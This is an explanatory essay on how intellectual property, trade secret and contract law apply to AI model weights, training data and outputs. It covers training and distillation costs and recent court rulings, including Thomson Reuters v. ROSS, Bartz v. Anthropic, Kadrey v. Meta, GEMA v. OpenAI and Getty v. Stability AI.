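# How Legal Rules on Model Weights, Data and Outputs Shape the AI Market

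## What can be owned in an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that learned its task from examples instead of following instructions that somebody wrote out. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words of text. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, offer closed models, which users access through a paid service while the company or its chosen hosts keep the weights. Others, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

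The United States has no statute on who owns an AI model, so courts apply older law to its parts. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) that the law treats code, weights, datasets and outputs differently. These differences affect who can make money from AI, because they determine which copying a company can stop. They also affect safety. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for criminals, and whoever controls the weights chooses the model's users and safeguards.

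### From training data to outputs

Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a convenient example because the institute published the model's data, code, weights and costs. The larger version has 32 billion weights.

Developers make training data by gathering web pages, scientific papers and code, removing low-quality material and splitting the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olmo's main training run used 5.5 trillion tokens. Copying text from the open web costs little more than bandwidth and storage, and anyone can do it, whether or not its writers consent. Synthetic data, which is text that developers generate with other models, costs much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the resources used to build Olmo 3, reports that generating its synthetic data took 4.9 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working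 for an hour). All the final training runs together took 1.49 million, but on a different chip, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A rival can download Olmo's finished dataset, whereas outsiders who want similar data to a closed model's have to return to the raw sources and redo the cleaning.

Pretraining turns the text into weights. The model predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate of the work as 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N weights and D tokens, or about 10²⁴ for Olmo. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, the whole training process took 56 days, including 47 days of pretraining, on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2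 per chip-hour.

A trained model is a file. At two bytes per weight, Olmo's takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The software developer Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is a 1.56-terabyte download, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running a model that size takes expensive hardware, but copying it costs almost nothing and the copy is as good as the original. Anyone can get Olmo's file, while a closed model's file is accessible only to some employees, the companies that host it and any thief who gets past the security.

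Whoever copies a model's weights avoids the cost of the research behind it as well as the cost of the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. They put the share of final runs at 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

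Someone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than pretraining because it starts from weights that already work. After releasing Olmo 3, the institute trained it for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same hourly rate, and got a better version, Olmo 3.1. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining another model took about 235,000 of roughly 250,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning and alignment took about 4,000. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if its owner sells that as a service.

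Every user can see a model's outputs, and a developer can use them to copy some of what the model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers collected from another, the teacher. Wani and colleagues, who work at Lenovo, estimated the cost of distillation for a student with 8 billion weights and compared it with the cost of fine-tuning and of training a model of the student's size from scratch. Their example used a DeepSeek teacher with 685 billion weights and about 800,000 sample answers. The dollar figures below are their hours priced at Olmo's $2 rate.

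| Way to get a capable 8-billion-weight model | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on 36 trillion tokens | 1,263,158 | $2.5 million |
| Fine-tune an existing model on 10 billion tokens, three passes | 1,053 | $2,100 |
| Distil from the large teacher, about 600 million tokens | 622 | $1,200 |

The 2,000-fold saving in the last row leaves out the student's original training. The student was Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so the 622 hours come on top of the 1.26 million in the first row. The distiller still gets the saving because Alibaba gave the weights away. Most of the 622 hours were spent generating answers with the teacher model. A distiller who buys the answers from the teacher's owner needs only about 21 hours to train the student. At the $15 per million output tokens that Willison lists for Kimi K3, 600 million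 tokens would cost $9,000.

The gains from distillation can be large. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 per cent on a competition mathematics test, and a version distilled from DeepSeek's model scored 50 per cent. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points to a known weakness of learning by imitation: the student learns the teacher's answers but not how it recovers from mistakes, which long tasks require. A distilled model may therefore come close to the original on benchmarks but fall well short of it on a job that takes hours.

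Models made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model, or by training on its outputs, are derivative models.

### Why a copied file earns nothing by itself

An economic model in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives the condition under which a company trains a model at all:

(p − c) × U ≥ F

Here F is the one-time cost of training, p the price per unit of use, c the cost of serving that unit, and U the expected use over the model's life, discounted to the present. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, estimates that a frontier training run in 2026 costs roughly $1.5 billion. If, for illustration, the company earns $5 per million tokens after serving costs, it has to sell 300 trillion tokens to break even.

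A rival with the same file has no training cost F to recover, so it can make money at any price above the running cost c. If the original developer matches that price, its margin shrinks towards zero and no amount of use will cover the cost of training. A company that foresees this will not spend the $1.5 billion unless it expects to earn the money back another way, such as by selling hardware or advertising, or has a state behind it.

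Prices can hold at first even after a model's weights become public. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven providers were already offering it on the OpenRouter marketplace, most at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence may partly explain the matching prices, since larger hosts need a separate agreement with the company.

Developers of closed models rely first on technical control. They never send customers the weights, so customers cannot copy them. Customers do receive the outputs, so developers can at best make copying these slow and expensive, for example by throttling accounts that appear to be extracting them automatically. Developers also keep their internal work secret. When technical controls and secrecy fail, they can turn to the law, for example against an employee who leaves with the weights or a customer who resells what they agreed not to share.

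### The legal tools

Section 102 of the Copyright Act protects original works of authorship fixed in a lasting form, but not ideas, processes, systems or methods of operation (govinfo, *Subject matter of copyright*). The Supreme Court drew that line in *Baker v. Selden* in 1879, when it held that the author of a book on a bookkeeping system could stop people from copying the book but not from using the system. Copyright also requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that his software had made on its own. He lost in the appeals court, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

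Writers generally hold copyright in the texts used to train a model, but the defence of fair use permits some copying without their permission. Copyright also covers the code that the developer's programmers write. Lawyers dispute whether it can cover the model's weights. An output with no human author gets no copyright.

Almost any kind of information, including model weights, can be a trade secret. The federal statute, in govinfo's *Title 18*, requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. People break the law if they acquire a trade secret that they know, or have reason to know, was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. They can also break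 the law by using or disclosing the secret without consent if they knew or should have known it was obtained that way.

Trade secrets need no registration and have no fixed term, but protection ends when the secrecy does. The trade secret statute allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a lab that trains its own model to the same standard owes nothing to an earlier developer. Distillation looks much like reverse engineering, but lying to get an account for it may amount to misrepresentation.

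AI companies can use their terms of use to forbid things that neither copyright nor trade secret law forbids. But these terms are a contract, so they bind only those who agreed to them. If a customer posts a model's answers online and a stranger trains on them, the provider has a claim against the customer for breach of contract, but probably no such claim against the stranger.

Within that limit, contracts can cover a great deal. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that they have become the main way for AI vendors to control what their systems learn. McCabe, who negotiated technology deals for twenty years, describes how ordinary clauses combine to give vendors this control. The vendor sells a service, so the customer never acquires the system. The customer owns the "output", which the contract defines as only the text or image that comes back. The vendor keeps anything the contract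 leaves out and any improvement, even one that came from the customer's data. Bans on reverse engineering and on training competing models then stop the customer from reproducing what the vendor keeps. In McCabe's example, a bank's transaction records and corrections make a vendor's fraud detection model much better, and after the contract ends the vendor sells the improved model to the bank's competitors.

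McCabe objects that copyright deliberately leaves systems and methods free to use, and that these contracts restrict them again. Under the doctrine of copyright preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Appeals courts disagree about how far the doctrine applies to contracts. The Seventh Circuit enforced a contract that restricted the use of an uncopyrightable database, reasoning that a contract creates duties between its parties, not rights against everyone else. The Fifth Circuit refused to enforce restrictions on functional parts of software. McCabe wants judges to ask whether a contract gives one side exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves free, whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would recreate a right that copyright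 law withholds.

The consent argument is the weaker one, at least for large customers. In the bank example in *Shadow Derivatives*, the contract expressly assigns trained models and "generalized learnings" to the vendor. The bank's lawyers could have read that clause, even if nobody could have put a price on it. The competition argument is stronger because the bank's rivals and the vendor's potential competitors are affected without having signed the contract.

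An open licence gives everyone permission in advance, subject to conditions. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, let people use it freely but required companies above a certain size to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, anyone who sells access to models as a business and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such conditions are easier to enforce if the licensor holds copyright, because a user who ignores them infringes it even without having agreed to a contract. Without an underlying right, the licensor has to show that the user accepted the terms.

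Patents and the EU's database right play a smaller part. A patent can cover a specific technical improvement in how models train or run, but bare numbers such as weights do not qualify, and the inventor has to disclose the method. For 15 years, the database right protects EU-based makers who invested heavily in a collection against others extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights could count as such a collection and that the right would extend to fine-tuned versions. However, the EU's Court of Justice disregards money spent on creating data rather than collecting it, which is a serious obstacle to protecting weights, since training produces them.

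### Property, liability and inalienability rules

Rights also differ in how strongly the law protects them. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) developed the standard way of describing this in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, nobody may take or use a thing without its owner's consent, so the owner can name a price or refuse. Under a liability rule, others may take or use it without consent if they pay a price that a court or the state sets. An inalienability rule forbids or limits a transfer even when the owner and buyer agree. One thing can fall under several of these rules at once. For example, a neighbour can't take a house without the owner's consent, but the government can take it for a road if it pays compensation.

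"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" illustrates the case for liability rules with a tract of land that has 1,000 owners, each of whom values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each, or $10 million in total, to have a park there. Everyone could gain, but the deal may fail if some owners hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus. A price set by the state solves that problem but may underpay an owner who really does value their plot at $12,000. The case for inalienability rests on harm to outsiders. If an owner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and they are too many and too scattered to pay the owner not to sell. Where the harm plainly exceeds the gain, banning the sale costs less than calculating damages for everybody.

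Later scholars have challenged parts of this. *Optional Law in Property* reports that many argue liability rules can work better than property rules even where bargaining is easy, while property lawyers reply that the critics' examples do not come from property law.

A hypothetical leak shows how each rule would apply to a model. An employee of a lab called Alder copies the weights of the lab's newest model and posts them on a download site. Birch, a rival, wants to offer the model to its own customers.

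Under a property rule, Birch needs Alder's consent, and a court will order Birch to stop if it goes ahead without it. Trade secret law comes close to a property rule here, since Birch has every reason to know that the weights leaked. But if the file stays online for months and thousands of people download it, Birch can argue that the secret no longer exists. The holdout problem hardly arises, because one owner and one buyer can negotiate. A developer who needs permission from everyone who wrote its millions of training texts is in a position much more like that of the town that wants a park.

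Under a liability rule, Birch may use the weights but must pay what a court thinks they are worth. American trade secret law already allows this in limited cases. According to the text on govinfo, a court may allow continued use for a reasonable royalty in exceptional circumstances where an injunction would be inequitable. Setting the royalty would be hard because a court could base it on the cost of the final training run, the much larger research budget behind it, or the sales Alder stands to lose, and these may differ by a factor of ten or more.

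Now suppose the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A property rule does not address that danger, because Alder can still sell the weights to Birch or anyone else. Neither does a royalty, which pays Alder while the public bears the risk. Only an inalienability rule restricts the transfer itself. The state could ban transfers completely or allow them only to companies that meet a security standard. But even a complete ban works only on people the state can find and punish. It can find Birch, which has an address and a legal department, but it has no address for the anonymous users who downloaded the file in the first week.

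Alder's leak raises the same questions as real disputes over data, weights and outputs. One is who ends up in control. The answer can differ for each of these, so a company may keep control of its weights but lose control of what others learn from its outputs. Another question is what can spread as a result. Proliferation, the spread of a model or its capabilities to people whom neither its developer nor a government can control, depends on how many copies exist and how cheaply others can make more.

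Ownership rules affect who has a reason to pay for safety work. If Alder keeps exclusive control of the model, it has income to pay for testing and a reputation to lose if the model does harm, though it can also use that control to keep outside testers away. If Birch gets the model by paying a royalty, the payment doesn't oblige it to test the weights or keep Alder's safeguards in place.

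## Training data: the Westlaw ruling and the Anthropic book settlement

Developers train models on other people's writing, usually without asking. In the United States, whether they need permission depends mostly on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original
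- the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a factual summary
- the amount copied
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

The Act gives no formula for combining them. In the AI cases so far, purpose and market effect have mattered most.

### Westlaw's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that American lawyers use to find court rulings. Nobody owns the rulings, but Thomson Reuters's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of a point of law that link to the passage they summarise. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million rulings. It trained the search engine on Westlaw's headnotes but never showed them to users.

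The appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from rulings, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross therefore got both the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgement about which passage supports which rule.

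ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the court that it had used only 0.076 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas of the District of Delaware, had at first left fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute, leaving the rest for trial, the ABA Journal reported. ROSS's own expert had helped to identify those 2,243 by picking out 2,830 headnotes whose wording was close to the memo questions but far from the underlying ruling. Bibas then compared the texts and selected the headnotes for which he found that no reasonable juror could deny copying.

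The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross argued that the headnotes were not original enough for copyright. Under Westlaw's guidelines, editors generally follow the court's language but also pick the most important points, include only essential facts and make each headnote understandable on its own. The court found a "creative spark" in the headnotes. Bibas had compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates by choosing what to cut away.

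Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. The doctrine denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give someone control of the idea. The objection is strong for headnotes in general, since a lawyer can state a simple rule of law accurately in only so many ways. It is weaker for these headnotes because Bibas had chosen the ones that differed clearly from the wording of the judicial opinions, so each point could be stated in at least two ways. But two is still a small number, and a rival who wants to state the law precisely has little room to avoid both wordings.

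The court held that Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. Ross ran advertisements comparing its product with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, says the court cared about what the model was for. Sag (2025), a law professor, criticised the court's reasoning on this point in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. He pointed to cases in which courts allowed companies to copy whole works to build a tool that did not replace them, such as a plagiarism checker or Google's book search. Ross's engine didn't reproduce headnotes either. But unlike Google Books, which did not compete with the books it copied, Ross competed with the product that contained the headnotes.

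Thomson Reuters claimed three kinds of market harm, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It argued that Ross's product replaced Westlaw for some customers. It also argued that Ross's copying took away its exclusive ability to train AI tools on the headnotes, as it had done for its own search function, WestSearch Plus, and damaged a potential market in licences for training data. Bibas had accepted that last market as "obvious", as quoted in Sookman's *AI training copyright infringement and fair use* (2025). According to the summary in Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), the appeals court found harm to the value of the headnotes and to their potential markets. The summary also lists "substantial copying" among the reasons against Ross, although Bibas had decided the amount factor in Ross's favour.

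Ross had asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters had refused, which is awkward for the licensing argument. The ruling gives Thomson Reuters what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule over its headnotes, so it can keep them for its own AI and turn competitors away at any price. Copyright doesn't cover the law itself, so a rival may still hire lawyers to read court opinions and write new questions. That costs more, and it was too late for Ross to try it, since the company had shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

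The decision's reach is disputed. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross's system did not generate text, that headnotes are less creative than most works in the other AI lawsuits, and that Ross competed more directly with its source. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision and sees it as a warning to generative AI defendants, as described in its article *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

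A company that trains on a newspaper's archive to sell news summaries looks a good deal like Ross. The resemblance is much weaker for a company whose general chatbot was trained on millions of novels but is used mostly for code and emails.

On December 2, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026).

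### Anthropic's two libraries

Anthropic obtained books in two ways, which Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco treated differently in his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, mainly Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of print books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It kept the files in a central library, from which it chose books for training.

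Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not claimed that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave users copies of their books, so he had no infringing outputs to consider. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had paid for. But he ruled that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic later used some of them for a lawful purpose. He left that claim for trial.

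Alsup also rejected the authors' claim to lost licence fees for training, reasoning that copyright does not entitle them to that market. He and Bibas disagree on this point. The argument against counting the lost fees is that doing so is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if training without permission is unlawful, which is what the court has to decide. Copyright owners can answer that AI companies now buy such licences, so the market exists. But some of those companies may be paying partly to avoid a lawsuit, in which case the market depends on the legal uncertainty.

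Anthropic settled before the trial. The $1.5 billion agreement, which received final approval in July 2026, covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each before lawyers' fees. The number of books is far below seven million because the pirate collections held many duplicates and the class included only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and its copies of them. It kept its scanned books and its models, though whether a model can itself be an infringing copy is a separate dispute. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about its past conduct, gives it no licence for future training and leaves authors free to sue over outputs.

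### The price of a book

An American copyright owner who registered in time can ask for statutory damages without having to prove a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table applies these amounts to the books in the settlement and to a hypothetical start-up that pirated 10,000 books.

| Price per book | 482,000 books | 10,000 books |
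|---|---|---|
| $750 (usual statutory minimum) | $362 million | $7.5 million |
| $3,000 (Anthropic settlement) | $1.45 billion | $30 million |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion | $300 million |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.3 billion | $1.5 billion |

Anthropic paid four times the statutory minimum and 2 per cent of the statutory maximum. The payment was about 12 per cent of the $13 billion funding round it announced the same week as the settlement, and about as much as the estimated cost of a single frontier training run in 2026. Damages at the statutory maximum would have been more than five times the whole round, so a company facing even a small chance of that verdict has good reason to settle.

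For a small developer the lower rows hardly matter, because the minimum is enough to ruin it. The $2.75 million spent training Olmo 3 would cover damages for about 3,700 books at $750 each, or about 900 at the settlement price. But lawyers working for a share of the winnings have little reason to sue a developer with no money. Ross, however, was sued by a competitor, which stood to gain whether or not Ross could pay.

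Buying the books would have been far cheaper for Anthropic. If a used copy costs $20 to buy and scan (an illustrative assumption), 482,000 books would cost $9.6 million, less than 1 per cent of the settlement. A well-funded start-up can afford that, though it is more than three times the cost of Olmo's training run. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer has to pay for a copy, but the money may go entirely to second-hand booksellers because authors get nothing from the sale of a used book.

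The settlement worked much like a liability rule, because Anthropic took the books first and a court later approved a price. The settlement also avoided the holdout problem that Calabresi and Melamed illustrated with 1,000 landowners. Lawyers negotiated one price for the whole class, and owners who disliked it could opt out and sue separately, but no owner could block the deal. A developer that wants to pay before it trains has no comparable procedure.

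### Market dilution and the OpenAI litigation

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he thought that in many circumstances it would still be illegal without permission because of its effect on the market.

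Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but tests designed to extract it produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular, as Alsup had. He found the third theory, market dilution, the most promising, though the authors had barely raised it. A model trained on romance novels can produce an endless supply of new ones, which may take sales from human novelists and reduce their incentive to write, even if none copies a protected sentence. The authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this, and Meta's expert had found no effect on sales of their books.

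Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Chhabria replied that a school does not let one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria's argument is stronger economically, because the number of new books depends on how much time and money it takes to write one. It is less clear whether this should matter in copyright law. Courts usually look for harm from copying a work's protected expression, whereas a novelist who loses readers to an original AI novel is harmed by competition.

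Some evidence for dilution appeared after the ruling. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of 50 well-known authors by trained writers and AI models. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models were only prompted. After a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, they preferred the AI versions for both style and quality. The median cost was $81 per author. The experiment used short passages and measured preferences instead of sales. It also tested training on one author at a time, so it supports a claim against someone selling imitations of a particular novelist better than a claim against the developer of a general model.

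The largest group of cases is in New York, where the court has combined the *New York Times*'s 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft with suits by authors and other publishers. The *Times* is in a stronger position than the authors in *Kadrey* because its complaint included long passages that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word, and because it sells licences to AI companies, including one to Amazon that the *Wall Street Journal* valued at $20 million to $25 million a year.

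On September 1, 2026, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the OpenAI litigation. Such a statement gives the government's view of a case in which it isn't a party, and the court may disregard it. Ross cited the statement to the Third Circuit in its own defence, but Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross four weeks after the filing. Its decision doesn't bind the New York court hearing the OpenAI litigation, because New York is in a different circuit.

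### Who gains from paid licences

A common argument for free use of training data is that only rich companies could afford to license it all. Published prices partly support this. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, more than twenty times the cost of Olmo's training run. That same year, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay a total of $5,000 per book for three years of use, split between author and publisher. At that rate, licensing the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion.

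The form of payment matters as much as the amount. A flat fee adds to the one-time cost of training, which a company with ten times the users can spread over ten times the sales. A royalty on each use would add to the running cost, so a small developer would pay little until it had customers. The big reported deals are mostly for fixed or guaranteed sums, which favours large companies. Exclusive deals and refusals to license are worse for newcomers than flat fees or royalties, and Thomson Reuters' refusal to license Westlaw content to Ross is the clearest example.

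Large companies have nevertheless argued in court for free use of training data, which would be odd if they expected licences to protect them from competition. They may care more about the immediate saving. Even Meta had trouble buying licences. According to Chhabria's opinion, it approached publishers and learned that many did not hold the necessary rights, which belonged to individual authors. Money alone does not solve that problem, though a collective licensing body could.

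The opposite worry is that free use will leave nobody to produce good data. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions and a major source of training text. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. But a training licence would not have kept those users, who left because the chatbot answered their questions. It would have paid the site's owner, not the volunteers who wrote the answers.

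Suppliers can also withdraw their data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used training dataset. Within about a year, sites had used their instructions to web crawlers to close off about 5 per cent of all the text in C4 and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. These instructions are only requests, so they hinder most the developers who respect them. They also shut out archives and academic researchers. For books, there is still little evidence of harm to suppliers.

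Neither approach has visibly slowed the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic kept releasing stronger models during the lawsuit and after the settlement. But no court has yet required a developer of general models to license all its training text, so a strict rule remains untested. The closest experiment is *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for which Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models with 7 billion weights on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing power, but much worse than Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which had trained on many times more text. A small developer can therefore build a decent model from public-domain and openly licensed text, but a full licensing rule could slow down developers at the frontier, who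 need far more text. Chhabria doubted that it would stop them, writing that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

Copyright owners might slow a dangerous capability by accident, for example if scientific publishers refused to license papers on viruses. But they would have no particular reason to withhold the dangerous papers, and copyright would not stop a developer from using the facts in them. A dispute over data also does not change a model that already exists. When Anthropic deleted its pirated files, Claude's users noticed no difference.

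Lawsuits give developers a reason to hide what they trained on, which makes outside safety research harder. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model named its datasets, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited that disclosure in their July complaint. Meta released Llama 2 the same month, and the accompanying paper described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have had commercial reasons for saying less, but a developer that publishes its full dataset now also gives potential plaintiffs a list of what it copied. Researchers need the same list to check whether a model learned a dangerous skill from particular documents, or whether its training data included the questions in a safety test.

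## Whether a model is a copy of its training data, and when it can be ordered deleted

Under its settlement, Anthropic had to destroy the books it had pirated but could keep its models. That distinction makes sense only if a model is not a copy of its training data. If the weights contain the books, the model and every duplicate of it may also be infringing copies. In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model is a copy and gave different answers.

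### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, which collects licence fees in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The Munich court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

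OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling a training dataset, but not that keeping a lyric in the weights counts as analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as still allowing training under the exception, provided the model does not memorise the works. This condition is hard to meet because a developer can't know in advance exactly which texts a model will memorise.

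The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court also granted GEMA's claims for damages and information. The judges knew that OpenAI could not easily remove the nine lyrics from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer in this position might filter its outputs, buy licences or retrain future versions. But a filter leaves the lyrics in the weights, so by the court's reasoning the copying continues. Moving the servers out of Germany would satisfy the storage order without changing the model. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

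The London case, the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's model for generating pictures from text. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had to drop most of its copyright claims before judgment. It had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, and it gave up its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore had to decide a narrower question under the UK law that forbids people to import or deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

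SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* notes that Smith agreed an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file can count. But she held that something which never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy, even if its maker copied works to produce it. She wrote that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and that they reflect patterns learnt in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Getty has appealed.

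The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* points out that GEMA showed the court lyrics the model had produced, while Getty argued about what kind of object a model is. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. There is evidence that the model stored some training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and found about 100 near-identical copies. A photographer who owned one of the copied images would have a much better case in London than Getty had, but with only about 100 copies found from 350,000 images, such claimants would be rare.

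### What courts have decided since

The same Munich court extended its reasoning on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, whose model generates finished songs from short prompts. GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but no melody. The model produced recognisable versions, though GEMA had to repeat one prompt 176 times. Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data and that GEMA had provoked the matches. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the court answered the first argument by noting that GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised these six songs, and the second by reasoning that the melodies must have come from the model because the prompts contained none. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the song.

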